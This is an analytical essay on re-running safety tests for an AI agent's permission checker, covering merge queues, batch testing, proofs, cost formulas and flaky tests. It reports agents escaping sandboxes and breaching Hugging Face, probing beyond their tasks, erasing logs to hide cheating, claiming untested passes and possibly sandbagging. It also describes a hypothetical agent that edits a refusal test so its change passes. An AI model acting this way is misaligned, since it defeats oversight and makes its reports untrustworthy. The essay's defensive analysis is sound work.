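Creadore is unusually precise about which code he tested. He reports that on 22 July 2026, commit 69cacd7 of Praxa passed all 1,027 unit tests, along with 89 tests in an environment compatible with the cloud service Praxa runs on. The copy he tested had no uncommitted edits, and the paper gives hashes for the list of source files and the test evidence.

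The paper's other results apply to different revisions, with a small experiment on command-line tasks tied to e801af0 and an inspection of deployed software tied to 705abdce. Creadore does not count evidence about one revision as evidence about another. He also audited a related application whose code contained uncommitted edits, and used those results only as background.

This rule is stricter than Alenezi's, which would let the team keep a pass after a change that could not affect it. The stricter rule is a good default for a published paper, because readers may find the result months later and be unable to check what has changed. But a team making 15 commits a day would need a way to keep relying on some results from earlier commits.

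Naming the revision does not make the tests stronger, though. Although Praxa's coverage measurement included all 363 expected source files, the tests executed 68 percent of statements and took 62 percent of branches (the alternative paths a program can follow at each decision), leaving 7,046 branches untested. In a permission system, a refusal is usually one branch of a decision, so a reader would want to know how many of the untested branches were refusals.

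Creadore also ran the tests himself, and the records of individual tests are not public. He is open about this and does not claim that the results show Praxa to be secure. Readers can rely on a clear statement of which version he says he tested.

### Agents that look for weak points

Reliability statistics assume that demands arrive independently of the software's weak points. Suppose a permission checker wrongly allows one forbidden command in 100,000. It has a 97 percent chance of passing a test in which it must refuse 3,000 randomly chosen forbidden commands. But an agent that needs a forbidden command to finish its task may keep trying variations until one works, then use that one every time. The checker's failure rate for this agent rises from 0.001 percent to 100 percent, although its code has not changed. If the agent shares that variation with other agents, the same happens for them.

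Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't solve this problem, because it also treats past tests and future use as samples of the same process.

Such demands were far from random in the Hugging Face incident. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that came up on a message board the agents had improvised. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. The agents seem to have looked for other routes mainly when the intended one was blocked, so a trial with a random selection of mostly solvable tasks would have tested the sandbox much less.

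Training can increase this pressure. OpenAI found that the model probed systems outside its assigned task more often as training progressed in one of the runs behind the main model in the incident. Some of these attempts helped it complete tasks and earned it a reward, which made it more likely to try again. A sandbox result from early in a training run may therefore be weak evidence about the model at the end of the run.

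Passing tests after a repair can also give false reassurance. After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and deployed the new version on 6 July. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown vulnerability. Three failed attempts are too few to give a useful statistical bound, but even repeating them 3,000 times would not have revealed a different weakness.

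Testing against an active attacker is more informative. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Such a test might show that a particular model found no way out of a particular version of the sandbox in 500 hours. There is no sound way to convert that into a probability of failure on demand. The result also becomes less relevant when a stronger model appears, even if the sandbox stays the same.

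A model attacking a sandbox to test it could also hold back, which would make the sandbox look stronger than it is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists deliberate underperformance among the risks the company is studying. Including a few known weaknesses in a copy of the sandbox would help, since a model that fails to report them is either holding back or not capable enough for the job.

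Several layers of protection reduce the risk, but by less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If two independent layers each miss 1 percent of random forbidden commands, together they miss one in 10,000. But an agent's commands need not be random, and an agent that has found a way through the first layer can concentrate on the second. OpenAI still recommends overlapping, independent controls. This is sensible because each layer takes time to defeat and gives a monitor another chance to notice the attempt.

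Praxa has not been tested against an attacker that adapts, and Creadore leaves such tests to future work. An audit of the related application used 80 fixed examples of text designed to manipulate an agent. Creadore cites other research in which adaptive attacks revealed weaknesses that fixed tests had missed.

### When AI writes the code, the tests and the report

OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The models would then help build the software that constrains them. Even if an agent introduces fewer defects per commit than a human developer, the same misunderstanding may appear in its code, its tests and its report.

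Suppose a developer asks an agent to change the permission checker so that it allows temporary files to be deleted. The agent assumes that everything in a temporary folder is disposable and overlooks the new backups there. It changes the checker, and an old test that expects a refusal fails. The agent concludes that the test is out of date, changes the expected answer from "deny" to "allow", and reports that all 1,200 tests pass. The report is accurate, but the agent can now delete the new backups.

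Mistakes shared by the code and its tests can have a large effect. Suppose the agent misunderstands a safety requirement in 1 percent of safety-relevant commits, and tests written by someone else would catch 90 percent of those errors. Then 0.1 percent of commits contain an undetected error, and the chance of at least one over 30 commits is about 3 percent. If the agent also writes the tests, repeats its misunderstanding in 80 percent of cases, and catches 90 percent of the remaining errors, the rate rises to 0.82 percent and the chance over 30 commits to about 22 percent.

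Asking a model to check its own work may not help much. Creadore compared a basic agent with one whose model also planned, checked its own work and undid failed steps. The second agent ran 42 rounds of checks over 36 attempts and used 37 percent more input text, but each agent succeeded in 17 attempts. The experiment included only 12 different tasks, too few to show that self-checking is useless. One possible explanation Creadore gives is that a model tends to overlook errors it has just made.

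Agents' reports of their own tests can also be unreliable. Earlier studies found agents claiming that tests had passed without running any. OpenAI's investigation found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs or message logs so that an automated grader would not detect their cheating. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use changed the logs available to its graders and monitors, and that it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Even so, these attempts are another reason not to let an agent write its own test record. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of agents' work in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

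Protected records would not have helped with the temporary folder, because the tests did pass. A better safeguard in that case is a program that lists every test whose expected answer has changed from "deny" to "allow" and every deleted refusal test. Someone who did not request these changes can then decide whether each is right. The list will usually be short, so the reviewer can examine it carefully.

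### What the 2026 incident reports blame

It would be easy to treat the 2026 incidents as examples of stale evidence, but OpenAI gives other causes.

| Incident | Cause given by OpenAI | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions by a long-running model, reported in July | Failures that existing evaluations did not capture | Tests never covered the case |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Unexpected coordination between agents, unknown vulnerabilities and indirect network paths | Closest to a case that tests never covered |
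| Internet access during training, 20 September | An error in the settings for DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses | Wrong configuration |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the September incident. The configuration error that caused it could have been introduced before or after the last test, so the cause alone doesn't make this a case of stale evidence. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

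OpenAI and Anthropic have both been affected. Anthropic has disclosed that its model Claude escaped testing and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

The table lists no cause in which a later change broke a safeguard that had passed a test. The incidents are much better evidence of weak tests and incorrect settings than of staleness. OpenAI still warns about staleness in its report on the Hugging Face breach: "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." OpenAI explains that environments change quickly and that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. The three commits that exposed the permission checker's temporary backups combined in this way. OpenAI offers the warning as a general lesson and does not claim that such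 a combination caused the breach.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. In the replay, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is a useful regression test that OpenAI can repeat after every change to the monitor. But it only shows that the monitor detects what those models did in July, and a later model may behave differently or write down less of its reasoning.

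### Do changes to safeguards trigger a new evaluation?

Most of the published triggers depend on the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability, and during development for a model with Critical capability. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. It later extended this requirement to all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI also began requiring an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before wider internal use of Astra. According to InfoCom, two of OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit.

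These rules make sense as a response to more capable models. But if a capability threshold is the only trigger for a new evaluation, developers could make hundreds of commits to a model's sandbox over several months without triggering one, as long as the model stayed at the same level.

Other triggers follow the stages of a model's development or the calendar. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under EU and Californian law, also defines its scope by model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports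 on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

The rule on integrations covers more than the model. The scheduler that bypasses the permission checker might count as a new integration, but deleting a check from an existing program probably would not. The six-month review could then come too late to help. At 15 commits a day, the permission checker would receive about 2,700 commits between reviews.

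OpenAI's proposal for safety cases focuses more on the safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases a goal it is still working towards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run.

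The guidelines cover this stage of training, not deployment. They recommend repeatedly using checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from frontier training runs, to attack the sandbox, the systems that host it and its network boundary. They also recommend attacking every service the model could reach during training. Each round would test a recent model against the current safeguards, so it could reveal faults introduced by earlier commits. A commit made just after one round would remain untested until the next.

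By November, OpenAI was evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage of development, with a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Together with the continuous attacks on its sandboxes, these evaluations come closest to covering changes in safeguard code. The permission checker's team could adopt the same approach, but it would still need to record which commit and which model were used in each attack. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the latest attacks tested the checker before or after someone deleted the backup check.

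## Deciding when to run the tests again

A team that runs its full gate often enough never has to rely on a very old pass. But each run takes time and money, so the team needs a rule for when to start one. It must also run the gate on the right version, which gets harder when several people are changing the code at once.

### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

A strict and simple rule is to run the full gate on every change before merging it. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.57 million changes at Google have failed tests at this stage since October 2025.

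But the tests usually run on the developer's branch, a copy of the code that split off from the main line some time earlier. If other people have merged changes since then, merging the branch produces a version that nobody has tested.

Suppose two developers start from the same version of the permission checker. Its is_backup function reports whether a file is a backup, given either a full path or a path relative to the current folder.

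- The path change makes is_backup accept only full paths and corrects every existing call to it. All tests pass.
- The move change adds support for a command that moves files. Before allowing a move, it calls is_backup with a relative name. It comes with a new test that tries to move a backup and expects a refusal. All tests pass.

The two changes edit different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict. In the merged version, is_backup no longer recognises the relative name, and the agent can move backups out of their folder. The new refusal test would fail on this version, but both gates ran before the merge.

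*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happened in the code for Uber's mobile apps. When two changes pending at the same time touched the same logical parts of the code, there was a 5 percent chance that the last one would pass alone but break the main line in combination with the other. With 16 such changes, the chance was 40 percent. Changes based on a version one to ten hours old had a 10 to 20 percent chance of breaking the main line, so even developers who updated their branches every morning would have caused breakages. In one week before Uber changed its system, the main line of its iPhone code passed all build steps only 52 percent of the time.

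These rates include code that no longer compiled, which is easy to notice, and they may not apply to a much smaller program. But most changes to a small permission checker touch the same logical parts.

### Merge queues

A merge queue tests each change as it will be after merging. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (Jungwirth, Gruber and Fraser, 2025) describes the simplest kind, which combines the first waiting change with the current main line, runs the tests, merges or rejects the change, and then takes the next one. In the example, this queue would merge the path change, combine the move change with the result, and reject the move change when its refusal test failed.

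Testing and merging one change at a time is too slow for large projects. Tests of BMW's driving software take 60 minutes on average, so BMW could merge only 24 changes a day this way, and about 400 are waiting. The permission checker's 15 merges a day would fit within that limit.

Busier projects test several changes at once by guessing which will pass. If changes 1, 2 and 3 are waiting, the queue tests the main line with 1, with 1 and 2, and with all three. If everything passes, it merges all three changes in the time it takes to test one. If change 1 fails, the other two results are useless because both versions included it, and the queue has to test changes 2 and 3 again. It could avoid this delay by testing every combination of the changes from the start, but that takes seven builds for three changes and 1,023 for ten.

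Uber's SubmitQueue uses a statistical model to predict which of these builds it will need. In 2024 Uber improved the predictions and stopped running builds it was unlikely to need. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that builds per change in one of Uber's largest repositories fell from 3.39 to 1.85, and the 95th-percentile wait fell from 34 to 19 minutes. A small change can also overtake a large one if the small change's tests give the same result with and without the large one.

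A wrong prediction in these queues wastes time, but it does not let a change skip its tests, as it can in predictive test selection. Jungwirth and colleagues make this point about their method, which postpones changes until night if they are likely to fail.

Faults can still get through a merge queue. To save time, some queues test two changes separately if the build tool's dependency records show no overlap. If both changes rely on a setting that those records omit, nobody tests the combination. Small effects can also add up. Before one release of Uber's rider app, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower. A merge queue might not have prevented this, because a test that compares each version only with the previous one can keep passing while small slowdowns accumulate.

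The queue can also be faulty. On 23 April 2026, GitHub's merge queue began producing incorrect merges for some projects when it handled several pull requests as a group. Merging one change undid others merged earlier. GitHub (2026) reports that the problem involved 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. It lasted more than four and a half hours, according to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026). A merge that removes a protection together with its test could pass the whole gate, so the permission checker's team should compare the list of tests in each run with the previous run's list.

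### Batches and the search for the faulty commit

A team that can't run tests separately for every change can test several changes together. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) describes combining the changes and running every test that any of them needs, once. If 50 changes need the same tests and the batch passes, the team has saved 49 runs. If the batch fails, the team has to search for the change responsible. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) cites a study in which batches of two or four reduced test runs by 44 to 50 percent in 85 percent of projects.

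The best batch size depends on how often commits cause regressions. If 0.5 percent of commits cause one, a batch of 20 passes 90 percent of the time. At 2 percent, it passes only 67 percent of the time, and searching failed batches for the bad commit starts to use up the test runs that batching saved.

These searches can be slow. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) examined 23 failed batches from the database SAP HANA, averaging 18 commits each, where a single search step can take several hours. The usual method, bisection, treats every commit as equally likely to have caused the failure, as *BISCEPTER* (2026) points out. Giving more weight to suspicious commits shortened the search in 18 of the 23 SAP batches and lengthened it in three.

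A batch's pass applies only to the version that contains all its changes. If commit 4 disabled a protection and commit 15 restored it, the batch passes, but the versions from commits 4 to 14 are unsafe. If the team later rolled back to commit 10, it would be running without that protection. Fixed batches also make a risky commit wait as long for testing as a harmless one. A rewrite of the command splitter shouldn't have to wait for 19 other changes before the team tests it.

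Coding agents can produce commits faster than even batched testing can handle. The programmer Steve Yegge has about 40 agents working on an online game, making 175 to 250 commits a day, and each build takes half an hour. Danjou recounts in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* that Yegge tried batches of ten, but his queue still grew to 166 changes. In theory, 48 builds a day could handle 480 commits in batches of ten, so failed batches and the searches for the faulty commits presumably took up much of the capacity. Yegge now merges 120 to 150 commits at once and has agents repair whatever breaks.

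Danjou, who sells merge queues, objects that the agents that made the changes have finished by the time repairs begin, so the agents doing the repairs have to work out what each change was for. That makes repairs harder, but a game can tolerate a broken main line for a while, and the permission checker could too, as long as the broken version is never used to guard the agent.

### Scheduled runs at Google

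Another option is to test the current version at regular intervals. Google began running tests on every change in 2009, when its testing platform started, but by 2012 it was running short of machines, according to Kondareddy and colleagues. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes the replacement. Developers were making about one commit per second. At busy times, the platform picked a version every 45 minutes and ran all the tests that commits since the previous pick could have affected. If five commits affected the same test, it ran once, on the last of them.

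As a result, most commits had an incomplete test record. For an average change, 48 percent of the affected tests passed, 43 percent did not run on that version, 7 percent were skipped for other reasons, and less than half a percent failed. Memon and colleagues also saw delays of up to nine hours.

Google still schedules its comprehensive tests this way. Kondareddy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a broken test takes one to two hours to show up, and four hours or more can pass before the developer hears about it or the system undoes the change. The system automatically undoes only changes that break at least ten targets, because the evidence against other changes is less reliable. If someone deleted the permission checker's backup check and only one refusal test failed, such a system would leave the change in place until a person acted.

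Any regression merged just after a scheduled run remains undetected until the next one. That may be acceptable on a main line where developers are still working, but it is dangerous if each merge goes straight into use.

### Changes to safety paths and the release commit

A team can also start a full run whenever a commit changes files in a safety-relevant directory. This focuses testing where a mistake would probably do the most damage, but it misses changes outside those directories. The trigger should also cover library upgrades and changes to configuration, the machines and the AI model.

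Running the full gate on the exact commit the team is about to release gives the most direct evidence about the version in use. The team then has to build the program from that commit and add nothing afterwards, because even a small last-minute correction creates a new version that has not passed. If the team uses this rule alone, a failure on release day may have come from any of 200 commits. None of these rules fixes weak tests, such as CrowdStrike's twelve cases.

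### Proofs also belong to one version

A formal proof can show that a function rejects every forbidden command, including those that were never tested. But the proof covers only one version of the source code, so someone has to check it again after an edit.

*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes the verification of the PikeOS microkernel, the small core of an operating system used in aircraft and elsewhere. Engineers wrote a contract for each function, stating what must be true before a call and what the function guarantees afterwards. The VCC tool turned the code and contracts into logical formulas, and an automatic prover checked them.

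VCC checks a function against the contracts of the functions it calls, without looking at their code. If a developer rewrote the permission checker's command splitter but kept its contract, only the splitter's proof would need redoing, whereas almost every test would have to run again. Changing the contract would also affect the proof of every function that calls the splitter. Proofs also depend on the tool and the machine. The PikeOS team had to adapt its contracts when VCC's language changed, and its results cover only single-processor machines.

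The team first tried to keep up with the product by copying each change into the version it was verifying. This took time away from new proofs, and the team later stopped updating that version. The proofs then applied to code that was gradually diverging from the product, and making the same claim about the product would have required adapting all the contracts in one large step. Automated checks reran the finished proofs to show which still held.

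Keeping proofs current is a lot of work, partly because they are long. The specifications for PikeOS's memory manager had five times as many lines as the code. For seL4, another verified microkernel, the Haskell and C versions together had about 15,000 lines of code, and the proof had 200,000 lines. These figures are from 2012 or earlier.

A proof that fails after a change does not always mean the program is wrong, since the prover may only need another hint. A developer in a hurry might instead weaken the requirement until the proof succeeds. Baumann and colleagues recommend separating requirements, which must stay the same, from hints, which developers may change freely. For the permission checker, changing a requirement should need the same independent review as changing a test's expected answer from "deny" to "allow".

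### Calculating an interval

When a regression would cause only ordinary costs, the team can calculate how often to run the gate. Suppose that:

- one run of the gate costs C
- each commit introduces a regression with probability p
- an undetected regression costs h for every further commit that developers add before the next run

If the team runs the gate every k commits, each commit's share of the cost is C/k. A regression is equally likely at any point between two runs, so on average it goes undetected for about k/2 commits and costs hk/2. Multiplying by the chance that a commit introduces a regression gives the expected damage per commit:

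cost per commit = C/k + phk/2

Running the gate less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−C/k² + ph/2 = 0, so k = √(2C/(ph))

If a run costs $200 and h is $40, the best interval between runs is about 45 commits when p is 0.5 percent and 22 when p is 2 percent. The permission checker gets 15 commits a day, so its tests would run about every three days in the first case and every day and a half in the second.

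| Commits between runs | Cost per commit, p = 0.5% | Cost per commit, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200.10 | $200.40 |
| 15 | $14.83 | $19.33 |
| 22 | $11.29 | $17.89 |
| 45 | $8.94 | $22.44 |
| 180 | $19.11 | $73.11 |

The interval doesn't need to be exact. It varies with the inverse square root of p, so an estimate of p that is four times too high or too low raises the cost only 25 percent above the minimum. The checker team's records give a range for p of 0.29 to 0.87 percent, which corresponds to intervals of 59 to 34 commits. The current gap of 180 commits is far outside that range and costs about twice the minimum.

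The quantity h is harder to estimate than p. It includes the time developers lose when they build on broken code and the extra work of finding the cause later. It should include only damage from regressions that the gate can detect, because running the tests more often would not reduce the rest.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

Suppose each further commit made while a regression goes undetected carries a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent destroys backups worth $20 million. Then h is $20,000, and at a p of 0.5 percent the best interval falls from 45 commits to two. If the chance were one in 100,000, h would be $200 and the best interval would be 20 commits. Nobody can estimate chances this small well enough to choose between the two intervals.

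Averaging is also the wrong method here, because the money saved on test runs can make up for many small losses but not for one that closes the company. And if the company deployed every merge but tested only every second one, untested versions would still guard the agent about half the time.

For versions that guard the agent, the team should therefore replace the formula with a strict rule that the exact commit must pass the full gate before use. The team can still use the formula to decide how often to test the main line, where a regression mainly wastes developers' time.

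Some teams can't reach zero untested commits, for example because the full gate takes a week. They could instead limit the chance of a regression by finding the largest number of untested commits, n, for which 1 − (1 − p)^n stays below a maximum agreed in advance. To be cautious, they should use the upper end of the range for p, 0.87 percent. A maximum of 5 percent then allows five untested commits, and a maximum of 1 percent allows one.

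The team can also make the worst outcome less severe by keeping a copy of the backups where the agent's account can't delete it. With that copy, a faulty checker could still cause a bad week, but the company would survive.

### Unreliable tests and retrying until green

All these rules assume that a failed test indicates a fault in the code, but a flaky test can fail on correct code. In an older analysis of one month of tests, Google found that flaky tests accounted for 84 percent of transitions from pass to fail.

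Even rare false failures are a nuisance in a large gate. If each of the permission checker's 1,200 tests fails falsely once in 1,000 runs, about 70 percent of gate runs on a sound version will contain at least one failure. The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test automatically and accept a pass on the second run. With one retry per test, false failures would stop only about one gate run in 800.

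The same remedy can hide a real fault. Suppose a commit introduces a timing error that lets a forbidden command through on 30 percent of attempts. A single run of the refusal test detects it 30 percent of the time. If the gate allows three attempts and accepts any pass, it catches the fault only when all three runs fail, which happens 2.7 percent of the time. If the agent also makes three attempts, it has a 66 percent chance of getting the command through.

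When a refusal test does not pass, the team should find out whether the checker gave an answer. If it gave none because the test machine lost its connection, running the test again is reasonable. If it answered "allow" to a forbidden command, that counts as a failure no matter how many later attempts succeed. The team should keep a record of every attempt.

To find out whether a commit caused an intermittent failure, the team can repeat the test on the old and new versions. Suppose it fails in six of 20 runs on the new version and in none of 20 on the old one. If the old version also failed 30 percent of the time, the chance of 20 clean runs would be less than 0.1 percent, so the commit almost certainly caused the failure.

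Flaky tests also cause errors in searches for a faulty commit. If a search takes six steps and each has a 5 percent chance of giving the wrong result, it will end at the wrong commit about a quarter of the time. Google's system sets the number of times to repeat a test based on that test's history of flaky results. Kondareddy and colleagues report that engineers checked more than 250 of the system's conclusions by hand and found only five wrong.

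A team can move a flaky test of the log format out of the gate until someone repairs it. But if the flaky test is the only one that tries to delete a backup, the gate is incomplete without it, and the team should treat the gate as not passed.

Coding agents can also make a failing gate pass by editing the code or the tests. Ziftci and colleagues built FlowAgent, which proposes repairs when a change at Google fails its tests before merging. Its instructions mention updating a test's expected values as one possible repair. It is designed to offer a repair only after the tests pass with it. Three experienced developers assessed its repairs for 195 failures and judged 131 (67 percent) correct. A pass that follows such a repair therefore needs closer review, and an agent that repairs the permission checker should not be able to edit the checker's refusal tests.

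### A policy for the permission checker

No single rule covers every case, but the permission checker's team can combine several with reasonable effort. The table assumes, as before, that 300 of the 1,200 tests are safety tests.

| When | What to run | If a test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before each merge | Affected tests and all 300 safety tests, on the merged version | Reject the change |
| Every night | Full gate on the latest main line | Find and undo the faulty commit |
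| Before deployment | Full gate on the exact commit, with the configuration and model it will run with | Keep the previous version |
| After a change to the model, libraries, machines or settings | Full gate on the deployed version in its new surroundings | Undo the change or restrict the agent |
| Every week | Full gate on the deployed version, even if nothing seems to have changed | Restrict the agent and investigate |

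With 15 merges a day, a simple queue that handles one change at a time is enough. The nightly run costs about $15 per commit, more than the formula's $9 minimum. The extra cost is probably worth it, because two or three safety-relevant commits arrive each day and a failure leaves only about 15 commits to investigate. When a deployed version must be rolled back, the team should return to a version that itself passed the full gate, not just to any earlier commit.

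The team must also decide in advance what happens when the gate can't run. GitHub Actions, which runs tests for many projects, failed for more than three hours on 26 May 2026. Techzine's *GitHub outage incorrectly reports accounts being suspended* notes that customers who ran their tests on their own machines also had problems, because GitHub still managed those machines centrally. Another outage in August lasted nearly eight hours and affected Actions for more than half that time, according to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. The permission checker's team should be able to start its gate without GitHub, and its deployment system should treat a missing result as a failure.

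Blocking the release should be the default. The previous version has passed the gate and keeps guarding the agent, so waiting a few hours usually does little harm.

Waiting is a poor choice if the previous version has a known flaw and the team is holding back the fix. In that case, the team should restrict the agent, for example by blocking it from deleting or moving files, or by pausing it.

An exception makes sense only if restricting the agent would do more harm than using an untested correction, perhaps because it handles urgent orders. The team should apply the correction alone to the version that last passed, run whatever safety tests it can on a separate machine, and record:

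- the exact commit, so that any further change ends the exception
- the checks that did not run, and why
- the person who approved it, who must not have written or requested the change
- any limits on what the agent may do in the meantime
- an expiry date and time, such as 24 hours later

The expiry only works if a program automatically withdraws the agent's access when the full gate has not passed by then. Each extension should need a new decision from a second person, because a busy team can easily renew a one-day exception every morning for six months.
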